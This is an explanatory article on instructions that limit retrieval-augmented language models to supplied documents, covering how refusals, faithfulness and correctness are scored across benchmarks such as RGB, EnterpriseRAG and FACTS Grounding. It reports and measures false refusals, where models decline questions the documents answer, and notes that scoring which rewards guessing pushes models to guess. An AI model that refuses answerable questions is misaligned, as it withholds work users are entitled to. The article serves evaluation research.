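# Instructing language models to answer only from supplied documents: refusal, faithfulness and their costs

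## What the instruction asks and how answers to it are scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. Organisations use it to get answers about material that was missing from the model's training data, such as internal manuals, or that has changed since training ended. Aalto University's *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a teaching page, describes five steps. A user submits a question. The system searches a collection by keyword, by similarity of meaning or by both, then adds what it finds to the prompt, often with an instruction to answer from that text. The model writes a response, and the user receives it, ideally with references to check it against.

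The model also brings what it absorbed in training. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state without any document in the prompt; the name refers to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG as a way of combining the two sources. They joined a text-generating model to a searchable index of 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia, and they wanted both to contribute. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, their system got 11.8% right in the cases where no retrieved document contained the correct answer. They listed this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy its answer out of a document would score zero there. (Some of the 11.8% may rest on clues in the documents and not on memory.)

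Many developers now add a context-only instruction, a sentence or two telling the model to answer only from the supplied documents and, usually, to say so when the answer is not there. An insurer, for instance, does not want its chatbot to describe what policies generally cover when the customer asked about one particular policy. Findings on whether models obey the instruction, and on how many good answers are lost when they do, depend heavily on what people count as obeying.

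### Reading tests with unanswerable questions

The pattern predates prompting. Early reading-comprehension tests gave a system a question and a paragraph that always contained the answer. A system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, a new version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They paid online workers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer, and required each to be on topic and to have a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

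On unanswerable questions, a system scored 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. Across the whole test, the best system of the time reached 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while humans reached 89.5. The same design had scored 85.8 on the older test. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because nearly half of the test questions had no answer. Roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both machines and people, exactly matched the decoy, a plausible but wrong answer in the passage.

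*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of the field, divides this task into detecting whether the text answers the question and then finding the answer. The 2018 systems each estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold, which Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned on a separate set of questions. Someone writing a prompt can set the threshold only indirectly, through the wording, and can find out where it falls only by running the system.

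### Source restriction and refusal clause

A typical context-only instruction combines a source restriction, which limits what the model may draw on, with a refusal clause, which specifies the reply when the documents do not contain the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in April 2025, includes a strict version. It begins with "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query". If the model does not know the answer from these documents, it must reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists.

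The guide also gives a more lenient version. It tells the model to use the supplied context by default, but adds that if the question needs other basic knowledge "and you're confident in the answer, you can use some of your own knowledge". This small change in wording removes the refusal clause and turns the source restriction into a preference.

An instruction can include either part without the other. Clarifai's *RAG Prompter* has a template that reads "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query", which forbids answering from memory but doesn't give the model the option to decline when the context is useless. A template that thenativefox posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face tells the model to use the documents and adds "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know", but it doesn't forbid answering from memory.

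Prompts differ in the condition that triggers a refusal. DataStax's *Generate Prompt* starts from a short template, "Answer the question based only on the supplied context", and adds a clause for when "you don't know the answer". Read literally, that clause doesn't apply if the model learned the answer in training, even when the context lacks it. The template then forbids the answer without calling for a refusal. DataStax's longer template avoids this problem because it calls for a refusal when the answer "cannot be found in the documentation". AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, which prints the default prompt of Amazon's Bedrock service, similarly tells the model to state that it "could not find an exact answer" if the search results don't contain the information.

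### Four states of the documents

The response the instruction requires depends on which documents the search step returned. Suppose a customer asks a ferry company's chatbot how much it costs to change a booking and how late they can change it. The true answer is 15 euros, up to 24 hours before departure.

When a retrieved passage states both the fee and the deadline, the model should give a full answer that reports both. Later work uses the term "sufficient context" for documents that contain enough information for a definite answer.

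The supplied passages may contain only part of the answer, such as the fee but not the deadline when the user asked for both. This is called partial support, a label that also covers documents that answer less precisely than the user asked ("a small fee applies"). The source restriction clearly forbids the model from supplying a deadline from memory, but most templates do not specify whether it should then state the fee or refuse outright.

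In the no-answer case, the search returned passages about cancelling a booking, which has its own fees. These are distractor documents, which are on the topic but don't contain the answer, and they serve the same purpose as the decoys in SQuAD 2.0. The instruction requires the model to refuse, even where it could answer correctly without them. The literature calls this negative rejection. In an example from Aalto University, the supplied text is a made-up creation myth, the question asks for the capital of Finland, and the right reply under the instruction is "Insufficient information".

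Suppose the search returns last year's price list, which gives an outdated fee of 10 euros. The instruction requires the model to answer from the document even if the document is wrong, so a reply can comply fully and still mislead the customer. If the model learned the correct fee in training, it faces a knowledge conflict and must still give the document's figure. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may instead revert to its training data when the context contradicts real-world facts, and recommends declaring the context the only source of truth for the session.

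All four states describe only the retrieved passages, not the company's whole collection. The right price list may be in the database but ranked one place below the cut-off. Retrieving more passages can help. In an AWS demonstration, raising the number from 3 to 10 produced a fuller answer to a question about a company's financial risks. The model can therefore be right to refuse even when the system has failed to retrieve the answer, and a customer cannot tell from the refusal whether the answer is missing from the collection or was just not retrieved.

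### Where the wording leaves the model to guess

The largest gap in the instruction concerns inference. A model needs knowledge from training to read a document, if only to know what the words mean, so a ban on "prior knowledge" cannot apply to everything. This problem arises even in a simple example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*. A user reports a router light that is "yellow and blinking slowly", the manual has an entry for "slowly pulsing yellow", and the prompt reads "Respond with only the text provided". The model copies out the right repair step word for word, but to find it, the model had to treat blinking and pulsing as the same thing, which the manual does not state.

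Arithmetic is a harder case. If a report gives revenue and costs but not profit, it is unclear whether the profit counts as being in the document. Google Cloud warns in a guide that a broad order such as "do not infer" can stop Gemini 3 from doing basic logic or sums, or from combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and to use no outside information. But a template for strict grounding later in the same guide includes "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts" and tells the model to refuse unless the exact answer is "explicitly written in the context", so a developer who copies it risks causing the same failures.

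The templates are even less helpful when the documents answer only half of a question. One template in *How to prevent ChatGPT-4 from answering questions that are outside our Context*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, instructs the model to refrain from speculation where "any part of the question" lacks support, but does not specify whether it should answer the other part. Amazon's phrase about an "exact answer" could lead a model to refuse when it has only an approximate one. A model could follow the line "If the context is insufficient, say so clearly" in Aalto University's *Knowledge, Retrieval, and Evaluation* either by refusing or by giving the fee and noting that the deadline is missing. The second response is obviously better for the customer, but a marking scheme that recognises only answers and refusals has no category for it.

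A model might also answer "no" when asked whether pets may travel in the cabin, even though its documents never mention pets. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, guidance for a 2026 model, advises against turning missing evidence into a factual "no". It recommends that developers define which claims need support, how much evidence is enough and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It also suggests keeping words such as "only" and "never" for rules without exceptions.

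These gaps matter more because models fill them differently. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as following instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had guessed more freely at what a developer meant, and warned that old prompts might need rewriting. Changing either the model or the wording of the instruction can therefore change the refusal rate.

### Refusals, coverage and faithfulness

A model can make two errors when deciding whether to answer. It can decline a question that the supplied documents do answer, which is a false refusal, or answer a question that it should have declined, which is a missed refusal. The false-refusal rate is naturally measured as a share of the questions with an answer in the documents, and the missed-refusal rate as a share of those without one. Some evaluators instead report what fraction of all refusals were false, which can be a very different number.

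Both rates are accurate only if each question is correctly labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected by hand 100 of their questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 were answerable, so a system that answered those 7 correctly lost points.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers rather than refuses. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Neither measure is very informative without the other, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the rest has perfect accuracy on answered questions.

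Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied documents support the claims in an answer, whether or not the claims are true. Correctness is agreement with the facts. In the ferry example, "10 euros" is faithful to the old price list but incorrect, while "15 euros", from memory, is correct but unfaithful. The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. "Helsinki", as an answer to a question that the documents do not cover, is neither kind, but it still breaks the context-only instruction.

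### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 100 questions, and the retrieved documents contain the answers to 70 of them. Without the instruction, the model answers all 100 and gets 76 right and 24 wrong. Ten of the right answers come from memory, on questions the documents do not cover. With the instruction, it gets 60 right and 8 wrong and refuses 32, 8 of them falsely. The example assumes that every answer the model still gives without support from the documents is wrong.

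| | Documents hold the answer (70) | Documents lack it (30) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction: right | 66 | 10 | 76 |
| No instruction: wrong | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Instruction: right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Instruction: wrong | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction: refusals | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Coverage falls from 100% to 68%. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 76% to 88% (60 of 68). The model refuses 8 of the 70 questions it should answer, a false-refusal rate of 11%, but those 8 make up a quarter of all its refusals. It fails to refuse 6 of the 30 questions it should refuse, or 20%.

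With the instruction, the model gave 16 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones. Of the right answers lost, 10 had come from memory, which the developer had asked the model not to use. The other 6 were in the documents, and the model should not have refused to give them. A better model could recover those 6 without disobeying the instruction, but not the 10 from memory.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. The model then scores 76 − 24L without the instruction and 60 − 8L with it. The two scores are equal at L = 1, where both are 52. If wrong answers do no harm (L = 0), the model scores higher without the instruction, by 76 to 60. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 3), the model scores higher with the instruction, by 36 to 4.

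SQuAD 2.0's scoring scheme awards a point for each correct refusal and nothing for a right answer from memory, so the same replies would score 66 without the instruction and 84 with it. To interpret a claim that the instruction "improved performance", readers need to know which of these scoring schemes the evaluators used.

### The break-even rule

The same scoring gives a rule for a single question. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 1 with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p. The expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Refusing earns 0. Answering is better when

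p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L).

At L = 1 the threshold is one half. This fits the example, where the model stopped answering 32 questions. If its remaining answers are the same as before, it had earlier answered 16 of those 32 correctly and 16 incorrectly. At L = 9 the model should answer only when its answer has at least a 90% chance of being right. If a refusal also carries a penalty c, for example because the customer then has to telephone, the threshold drops to (L − c)/(1 + L).

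Kalai and colleagues reach the same rule by starting with the confidence threshold. They propose that test questions carry the instruction "Answer only if you are > t confident", with a stated penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. Setting L equal to that penalty gives t = L/(1 + L). (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; the formula gives 3.) They argue that ordinary benchmarks teach models to guess, because a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise sets L at 0, so any guess has a higher expected score than a refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They add that retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better under such marking when the search yields no confident answer.

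A context-only instruction does not follow the break-even rule, because it makes the model refuse any answer that would come from outside the documents, however likely that answer is to be right. In the worked example, memory was right on 10 of the 30 questions that the documents did not cover, a probability of one third, which is the threshold for L = 0.5. If the harm L is lower than that, a model that obeyed perfectly, answering all 70 covered questions as well as before and refusing the other 30, would score worse than one with no instruction. The probability also varies widely between questions. A model's memory is almost certain to be right about the capital of Finland and almost useless on a ferry company's change fee, but a strict instruction makes the model refuse both. OpenAI's lenient version comes closer to the rule because it makes the use of memory depend on confidence, though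 it names no threshold and works only if the model can judge when it is likely to be right.

The case for the strict version has to rest on whether users can trace answers to a document, which this scoring leaves out. A lawyer or an auditor may have no use for a correct answer that nobody can trace. If such a user counts the 10 answers from memory as errors, the model scores 66 − 34L without the instruction and 60 − 8L with it, so the instruction improves the score when L exceeds 0.23.

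## Benchmarks that give every model the same instruction

In the worked example, one model ran twice, with and without the instruction. Most published refusal rates come from a simpler design, in which researchers give several models the same questions, documents and prompts. This is a good way to compare models, but the results depend heavily on which replies the researchers count as refusals and on how many of the questions can be answered from the documents.

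### RGB and its required sentence

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). The six models tested are now obsolete, but later researchers have borrowed RGB's measure of refusals.

Chen and colleagues based their questions on recent news so that the models could not answer them from memory. ChatGPT drafted a question and an answer from each article, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. For each question they fetched ten web pages through Google, split the text into short chunks and sorted the chunks by whether they contained the answer. The benchmark has 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Each prompt contained five documents, and in the test of negative rejection none of the five contained the answer.

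Chen and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that the documents might contain irrelevant or false information. If the documents did not contain the answer, the model had to write "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, produced this sentence in 24.67% of the English cases, or 74 of 300. Chen and colleagues also used ChatGPT to judge whether the replies conveyed in any form that the information was missing. By that count, ChatGPT had refused in 45% of cases, or 135 of 300.

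The lower figure measures how often the model declined in the required words, and the higher one how often it declined at all. The higher figure matters for a customer reading the reply, who would not care about the wording. The lower one matters if a company's software looks for the exact sentence so that it can pass the question to an employee. That software would have caught roughly half of ChatGPT's English refusals. In Chinese it would have caught about one in eight, because ChatGPT used the required sentence in only 5.33% of cases while the judge found refusals in 43.33%.

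The scoring method also changes the ranking. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model, came first in English with 31% when only the exact required sentence counted as a refusal. When the judge scored the answers, it came third with 35.67%, behind ChatGPT and ChatGLM2-6B. ChatGLM2-6B used the required sentence in only 10.33% of cases, but the judge found a refusal in 41.33%.

Exact matching misses a refusal if the model changes one word, and a judge model can count a hedged answer as a refusal. In RGB, the judge was also one of the models tested. But even by the more generous count, every model answered more than half of the questions it should have refused.

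The wrong answers look much like the decoys in SQuAD 2.0. Asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, ChatGLM2-6B answered Germany and gave medal figures from the 2018 games. When asked who would direct a film, it named a director whom a document had only linked to the project.

### RGB's other three tests

A second test mixed distractors with documents that contained the answer. ChatGPT's English replies contained the right answer 96.33% of the time with no distractors, 90% with three distractors among the five documents, and 76% with four. ChatGLM2-6B's accuracy fell further, from 91.33% to 57.33%.

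Chen and colleagues traced the errors to three causes. Sometimes the answer was far from the words that matched the question. Sometimes the documents contained speculation from before an event, such as a rumoured name for Apple's headset. Models also confused similar concepts, as when one gave Tesla's automotive revenue (16.86 billion dollars) in answer to a question about its total revenue (18.76 billion).

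This test counts a reply as right if it contains the reference answer, so wrong answers and false refusals both count as errors. ChatGPT's accuracy fell 20 points as the distractors increased. Some of that drop may come from the model following the refusal clause too readily, but the accuracy figures cannot show how much.

The third test used 200 questions that needed facts from more than one document, such as who the most valuable players of two Super Bowls were. The best English score was 60%, even without distractors. ChatGLM2-6B gave one answer for both halves of the question in 28% of its errors and ignored one half in another 28%.

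For the last test, Chen and colleagues chose questions that a model could already answer and put false answers into the documents. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly with no documents and 9% with the altered ones. It gave the required warning about factual errors in 8% of cases. The paper reports that the model supplied the right answer after 57.14% of the errors it detected, but with 100 English questions and so few detections, this is probably 4 out of 7.

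These last results are weak evidence about context-only instructions, because RGB's prompt also tells the model to point out factual errors in the documents and give the correct answer. In this test, the model could only get that answer from memory. A model that gave the altered document's answer failed, even though a strict source restriction would require that reply. The mixed prompt probably distorted the refusal results less, because those questions came from news too recent for the models to remember.

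### Fewer refusals as documents are added

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model's training affects its refusal rate, a measure taken from RGB. A base model has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and adjust it to human preferences. The result is called an instruct model, and nearly all chatbots are instruct models.

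The researchers compared the two versions of four small open models. They retrieved one to ten Wikipedia passages for each question from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets. They instructed each model to extract the answer from one of the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

The refusal results that Cuconasu and colleagues plotted are for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. Given one passage that lacked the answer, the instruct version refused 30.23% of the time, and the base version seldom refused. Both versions tended to refuse less often as the number of passages grew. The researchers suggest that extra passages add more distractors, or that a longer prompt makes the model less likely to follow the instruction. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each added passage does both. The set of questions also changes, because fewer questions still lack an answer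 in their passages when there are ten, and those questions are probably harder.

A developer who adds more passages might supply the answer, but may also make the model less likely to refuse when the answer is still missing.

The base models did better on accuracy, by 20% on average. With ten passages, Llama 2's base version got 63.89% of the TriviaQA questions right, compared with 48.96% for its instruct version. The scoring favoured the base models, partly because a reply counted as right if it contained the reference answer, even if no passage did and the instruction therefore called for "NO-RES". A model could thus earn points by ignoring the refusal clause.

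Second, the researchers cut replies to Natural Questions off after 15 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Instruct models tended to be wordy when the prompt used the chat format from their training. A reply that opens with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses most of its 15 tokens before giving the answer. In that format, Llama 2's instruct version never scored above 3.36% on Natural Questions, a result that reflects the cut-off more than the model's ability to read.

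### EnterpriseRAG

RGB's questions are short, and its prompt asks for little besides an answer. Business prompts also specify a format, a tone and rules for citing evidence. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around such prompts because, they say, earlier benchmarks covered only parts of the problem. They say GaRAGe (Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) tests refusals but not contradictory documents or complex instructions.

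Miao and colleagues at China Mobile started from 491 user questions, mostly from the logs of systems in use in China. The questions cover energy, medicine, law, finance, party organisation and web search. The team used a language model to help attach an average of 8.4 requirements to each question, such as a role to play, a word limit or a rule for reporting missing information. The prompt in one legal example contained 12 requirements and 20 documents.

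They then paired the questions with flawed sets of documents to make 983 cases. In 447 cases, the documents include irrelevant material. In another 309, the documents contradict each other. The remaining 227 are knowledge gaps, in which the documents are on topic but don't contain enough to answer the question. Only 12 of the gaps occurred naturally in the logs, and the researchers constructed the other 215. They checked that their constructed contradictions were about as hard for models as natural ones. Twelve natural gaps would be too few for the same check.

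Miao and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025. Refusal rates on gap cases ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The table adds four other models, whose refusal rates come from the paper's comparison of judges.

| Model | Refused when information was missing | Pointed out contradictions between documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 42.3% |
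| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.8% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.6% | 28.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often but ranked tenth of the 13 models at noticing contradictions. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, with a score of 44.3%. A company that chose a model by refusal rate alone could get one that handles contradictory documents badly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly did better at refusing. In the gap cases, the refusal rate of Qwen3-235B's reasoning version was 18.1 percentage points higher than that of the standard version.

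The paper describes Qwen3-30B-Instruct as hallucinating in the other 93.4% of the gap cases, but the scoring does not show this. A judge model marked each reply only as a refusal or not, and its instructions were to count an answer from the tested model's own knowledge as a failure, even if it was correct. The 93.4% is therefore a missed-refusal rate, and some of those answers may have been true.

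On a sample of 50 replies, the judge model's refusal labels matched the human experts' agreed labels 87% of the time. Two other judge models gave almost the same refusal rates, but all three could share the same errors. With mistakes in about one reply in eight, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

The paper's most prominent finding is that, in the cases with irrelevant material, Qwen3-235B-Thinking satisfied 83.8% of the individual requirements, but only 26.8% of its replies satisfied all of them. Miao and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it to difficulty in combining requirements. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same result. A model with an 83.8% chance of meeting each of 8.4 requirements, independently of the others, would meet all of them about 23% of the time (0.838 to the power of 8.4), slightly less often than Qwen3-235B-Thinking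 did.

### Prompts with and without rules for evidence

Every model received the same prompts, but the prompts differed from case to case. Some contained an explicit rule for handling evidence, which Miao and colleagues call a knowledge interaction protocol. In the gap cases, 157 prompts had a protocol and 69 did not. The headline refusal rates therefore include many cases in which the prompt had no instruction for handling missing information.

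Miao and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect of protocols. With contradictory documents, all 13 models did significantly better when the prompt contained a protocol. When the documents had gaps, the change was significant for only 2 of the 13. Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often with a protocol in those cases, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that a contradiction is visible in the text, so a rule can direct the model to it. To notice a gap, the model must judge whether the evidence is sufficient and separate what it has read from what it already knew.

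The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because Miao and colleagues did not assign protocols at random. Legal prompts had an average of 3.45 such rules and web-search prompts 1.80, so prompts with and without protocols probably also differ in subject and difficulty. The category, as the paper describes it, also covers rules on citation and on which sources to trust, as well as rules on missing information, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of a refusal clause.

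Protocols may also have affected refusals in the 11 models where the difference wasn't significant. With 157 cases in one group and 69 in the other, a difference would have to be roughly 13 percentage points to reach significance for a model that refuses about 30% of the time. A protocol that raised refusals from 28% to 36% would be useful to a developer but would usually go undetected here. The sample for contradictions could detect differences of about 11 points, only slightly smaller, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain why protocols appeared to help so much more with contradictions.

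### How faithfulness benchmarks treat a refusal

Other benchmarks measure whether the documents support what a model says, which makes refusals hard to score. EnterpriseRAG, for example, divides the number of supported claims in a reply by the total number of claims. A bare refusal makes no factual claims, so the ratio is undefined, while a reply that states only one supported fact scores 100%. Miao and colleagues therefore also score how much of the relevant material a reply includes, weighting core claims at 70% and supplementary ones at 30%.

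*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem through an eligibility check. The benchmark, developed at Google, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The instructions vary in wording. One reads "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context", and others add demands about layout or tone. The request writers had to make sure that the document could answer each request, so a refusal is always a false refusal.

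Three judge models first decide whether the document supports every claim in the reply that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole reply. With this check alone, a model could get a high score by being vague or by refusing, since a refusal makes no claims that need support. The judges also decide whether the reply addresses the request. If all three agree that it does not, the reply is ineligible and counts as inaccurate. In the paper's example, the request is to summarise the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the ineligible reply says that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too".

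The check lowered average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Models may rarely have dodged the requests, or the check may have missed many evasive replies. When Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 labelled replies, each judge was right 67% to 70% of the time. The reported error rates imply that about two thirds of those replies had the same label, so always choosing that label would have done almost as well. A flat refusal is easier to recognise than a vague summary, but more of the evasive replies get through because all three judges must agree to reject a reply.

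On a separate set of 402 labelled replies, the judges also accepted between 32% and 56% of those with unsupported claims, depending on the judge. The top score in this first version, 83.6% for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, was therefore probably too high.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with better judges. In its December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led 15 models with 74.2%, and OpenAI's o4-mini came last with 29.3%. The order may have changed since, because the leaderboard is open to new models. The top score is lower than in the first version, but the judges also changed, so the drop does not mean that models became less faithful.

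Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5. Models that knew more did not necessarily stick more closely to the document either. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 57.1% of a separate set of questions from memory but scored 36.2% on grounding, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% correctly and scored 62.1% on grounding.

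Because one unsupported claim fails a reply, longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, a reply with 5 claims passes about 90% of the time and one with 20 claims about 67%. A model can therefore score low because a large share of its claims are unsupported, or because it makes many claims per reply, even if only a small share are unsupported.

FACTS Grounding and the gap cases in EnterpriseRAG detect opposite errors. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the gap cases and close to zero on FACTS Grounding.

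### Right answers after the evidence has gone

Most of these refusal tests count right and wrong answers together. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*. They drew on three datasets of questions that require several facts, removed the supporting passages from the collection, and counted three outcomes: refusals, wrong answers, and right answers. They call the wrong answers hallucinations and the right answers gold leak, because "gold" is the usual term for a reference answer.

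Suppose a question the documents no longer answer goes to a model. Each scoring method would treat the possible replies as follows.

| Reply | RGB, exact wording | RGB, judge | EnterpriseRAG | Zeng and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the required words | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Refusal in other words | Failure | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Right answer | Failure | Failure | Failure | Gold leak |
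| Wrong answer | Failure | Failure | Failure | Hallucination |

Zeng and colleagues compared two search methods, using the model Qwen3.5-Plus with up to eight searches per question. With the method that combined keyword search and search by meaning, the model refused 76.7% of the questions on average, answered 12.8% wrongly and answered 10.5% correctly. Nearly half of the answers counted as missed refusals were therefore correct. On HotpotQA, one of the three datasets, the model gave more right answers (18.0%) than wrong ones (16.0%).

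A gold leak may occur because the model remembers the answer or finds it in a passage that the researchers did not remove. Some leaks are probably lucky guesses, especially where a question has only two plausible answers. The leak rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model answered correctly from memory. It can also overstate disobedience, because an answer drawn from a leftover passage still follows the instruction.

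In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues also asked questions from the three datasets without any search, and the model answered 51.1% correctly on average. After they removed the evidence, it answered only 10.5% correctly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the figures were 59.6% and 3.8%. If the questions in the two tests were about equally hard, the model refused many questions that it could have answered correctly. In the worked example, 10 right answers from memory were lost in the same way.

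The other search method, LogicalRAG, lets the model search by keywords combined with "and", "or" and "not". Refusals rose to 82.8% with this method, and hallucinations fell to 8.3%. The researchers think this is because a failed keyword search makes it clearer that the evidence is missing, whereas search by meaning may still return related passages that look useful. If so, refusal rates depend partly on the search system, and a developer may be able to increase refusals without changing the instruction.

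### Results without a baseline

These refusal rates do not show the effect of the instruction, because measuring that requires a second run without it, as in the worked example. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 42.7% of the gap cases in EnterpriseRAG. Without any rules for evidence, it might have refused 10%, or even 40%, since developers also train models to admit when they do not know something. The rules could therefore account for most of its refusals or almost none of them.

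The same problem affects comparisons between models. A model that refuses more often than another may be better at following instructions, or it may be more cautious with every prompt. The difference matters to a developer choosing a model, because a cautious model will also refuse questions that the documents answer, and rewording the prompt may not change that.

A single run also doesn't show how many right answers a model loses because of the instruction. Zeng and colleagues' test without search comes close to measuring this, but it removes the documents as well as the instruction.

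In the base-versus-instruct study, Cuconasu and colleagues suspected that base models scored higher only because they ignored the refusal clause, so they did one run with only that clause removed from the prompt. Accuracy rose slightly for the instruct models, but the base models stayed ahead, so ignoring the clause did not fully explain their lead. On questions that the passages did not answer, both versions of Llama 2 7B gave more correct answers from memory without the clause. The clause had therefore been suppressing some correct answers in this small model, even though the instruct version had followed it in fewer than a third of the cases where it applied.

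## Experiments that change the instruction

To measure the instruction's effect, researchers have to give a model the same questions and documents and change only the prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) comes close to this. Its two prompts both tell the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context", and one adds a refusal clause. But both also require a reply format that lists "abstain" as one of two possible decisions, so the model can decline even without the clause. Other experiments change more things at once, and one author retracted a finding for this reason.

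### A strict prompt with no facts to use

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) compared a strict and a permissive prompt on 125 questions about a knowledge graph, taken from two public test sets. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

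The study had no search step. For each question, Canedo compiled 50 facts, comprising those that lead to the answer and others about nearby subjects. The strict prompt, which had no refusal clause, told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the facts it had used. The permissive prompt told the model to use the facts along with its own knowledge.

Canedo also ran the questions with their facts replaced, either by another question's facts or by the line "No facts are available". The scores are F1 (word overlap with the reference answer), from 0 to 1.

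| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

According to the paper's detailed sections, the 0.299 came from a third prompt, which told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. The paper's summary attributes it to the permissive prompt, but it doesn't quite belong in that column. It is best read as a measure of what the models could answer from memory when nothing restricted them.

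A score near zero, such as 0.035, is the correct result under the strict prompt. A model that has no facts and may use only the facts should refuse every question, and a refusal scores zero because it shares no words with the reference answer. A high score would mean that the model had answered from memory. Canedo also tried a second strict wording, "Base your answer exclusively on the facts provided below", which scored 0.019, so the result does not depend on one phrase.

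F1 does not distinguish refusals from invented answers, because both score zero, and Canedo does not report how many times the models refused. With no facts, they probably refused. The score of 0.005 with another question's facts is harder to interpret. Canedo attributes it to models declining to answer, but also writes that models do not detect a wrong set of facts. A model that copied an answer from the wrong facts would get the same score as one that refused, although only the refusal would follow the instruction.

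The permissive prompt's score of 0.231 with the wrong facts came almost entirely from the models' memory. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any facts, and 0.006 on questions where they had scored zero without facts. All the questions concern Wikidata entries, which were probably in the models' training data. A company's internal documents would not be, so a permissive prompt would produce few correct answers about them when the search fails.

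### The retracted finding

Canedo first compared models given the correct facts and the strict prompt with models given neither. The facts seemed to help on questions that needed one or two linked facts, but they seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that needed three and by 0.338 on questions that needed four. Canedo took this as evidence that facts written out as text interfere with reasoning over several steps.

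But the two groups of runs also differed in their prompts, which allowed only the models without facts to answer from memory. When Canedo used the strict prompt for both groups, the facts raised F1 by 0.809 on one-step questions, 0.521 on two-step questions and 0.268 on three-step questions. The gain on four-step questions was 0.147, but there were only 12 of them, so it could be due to chance. Canedo retracted the original finding.

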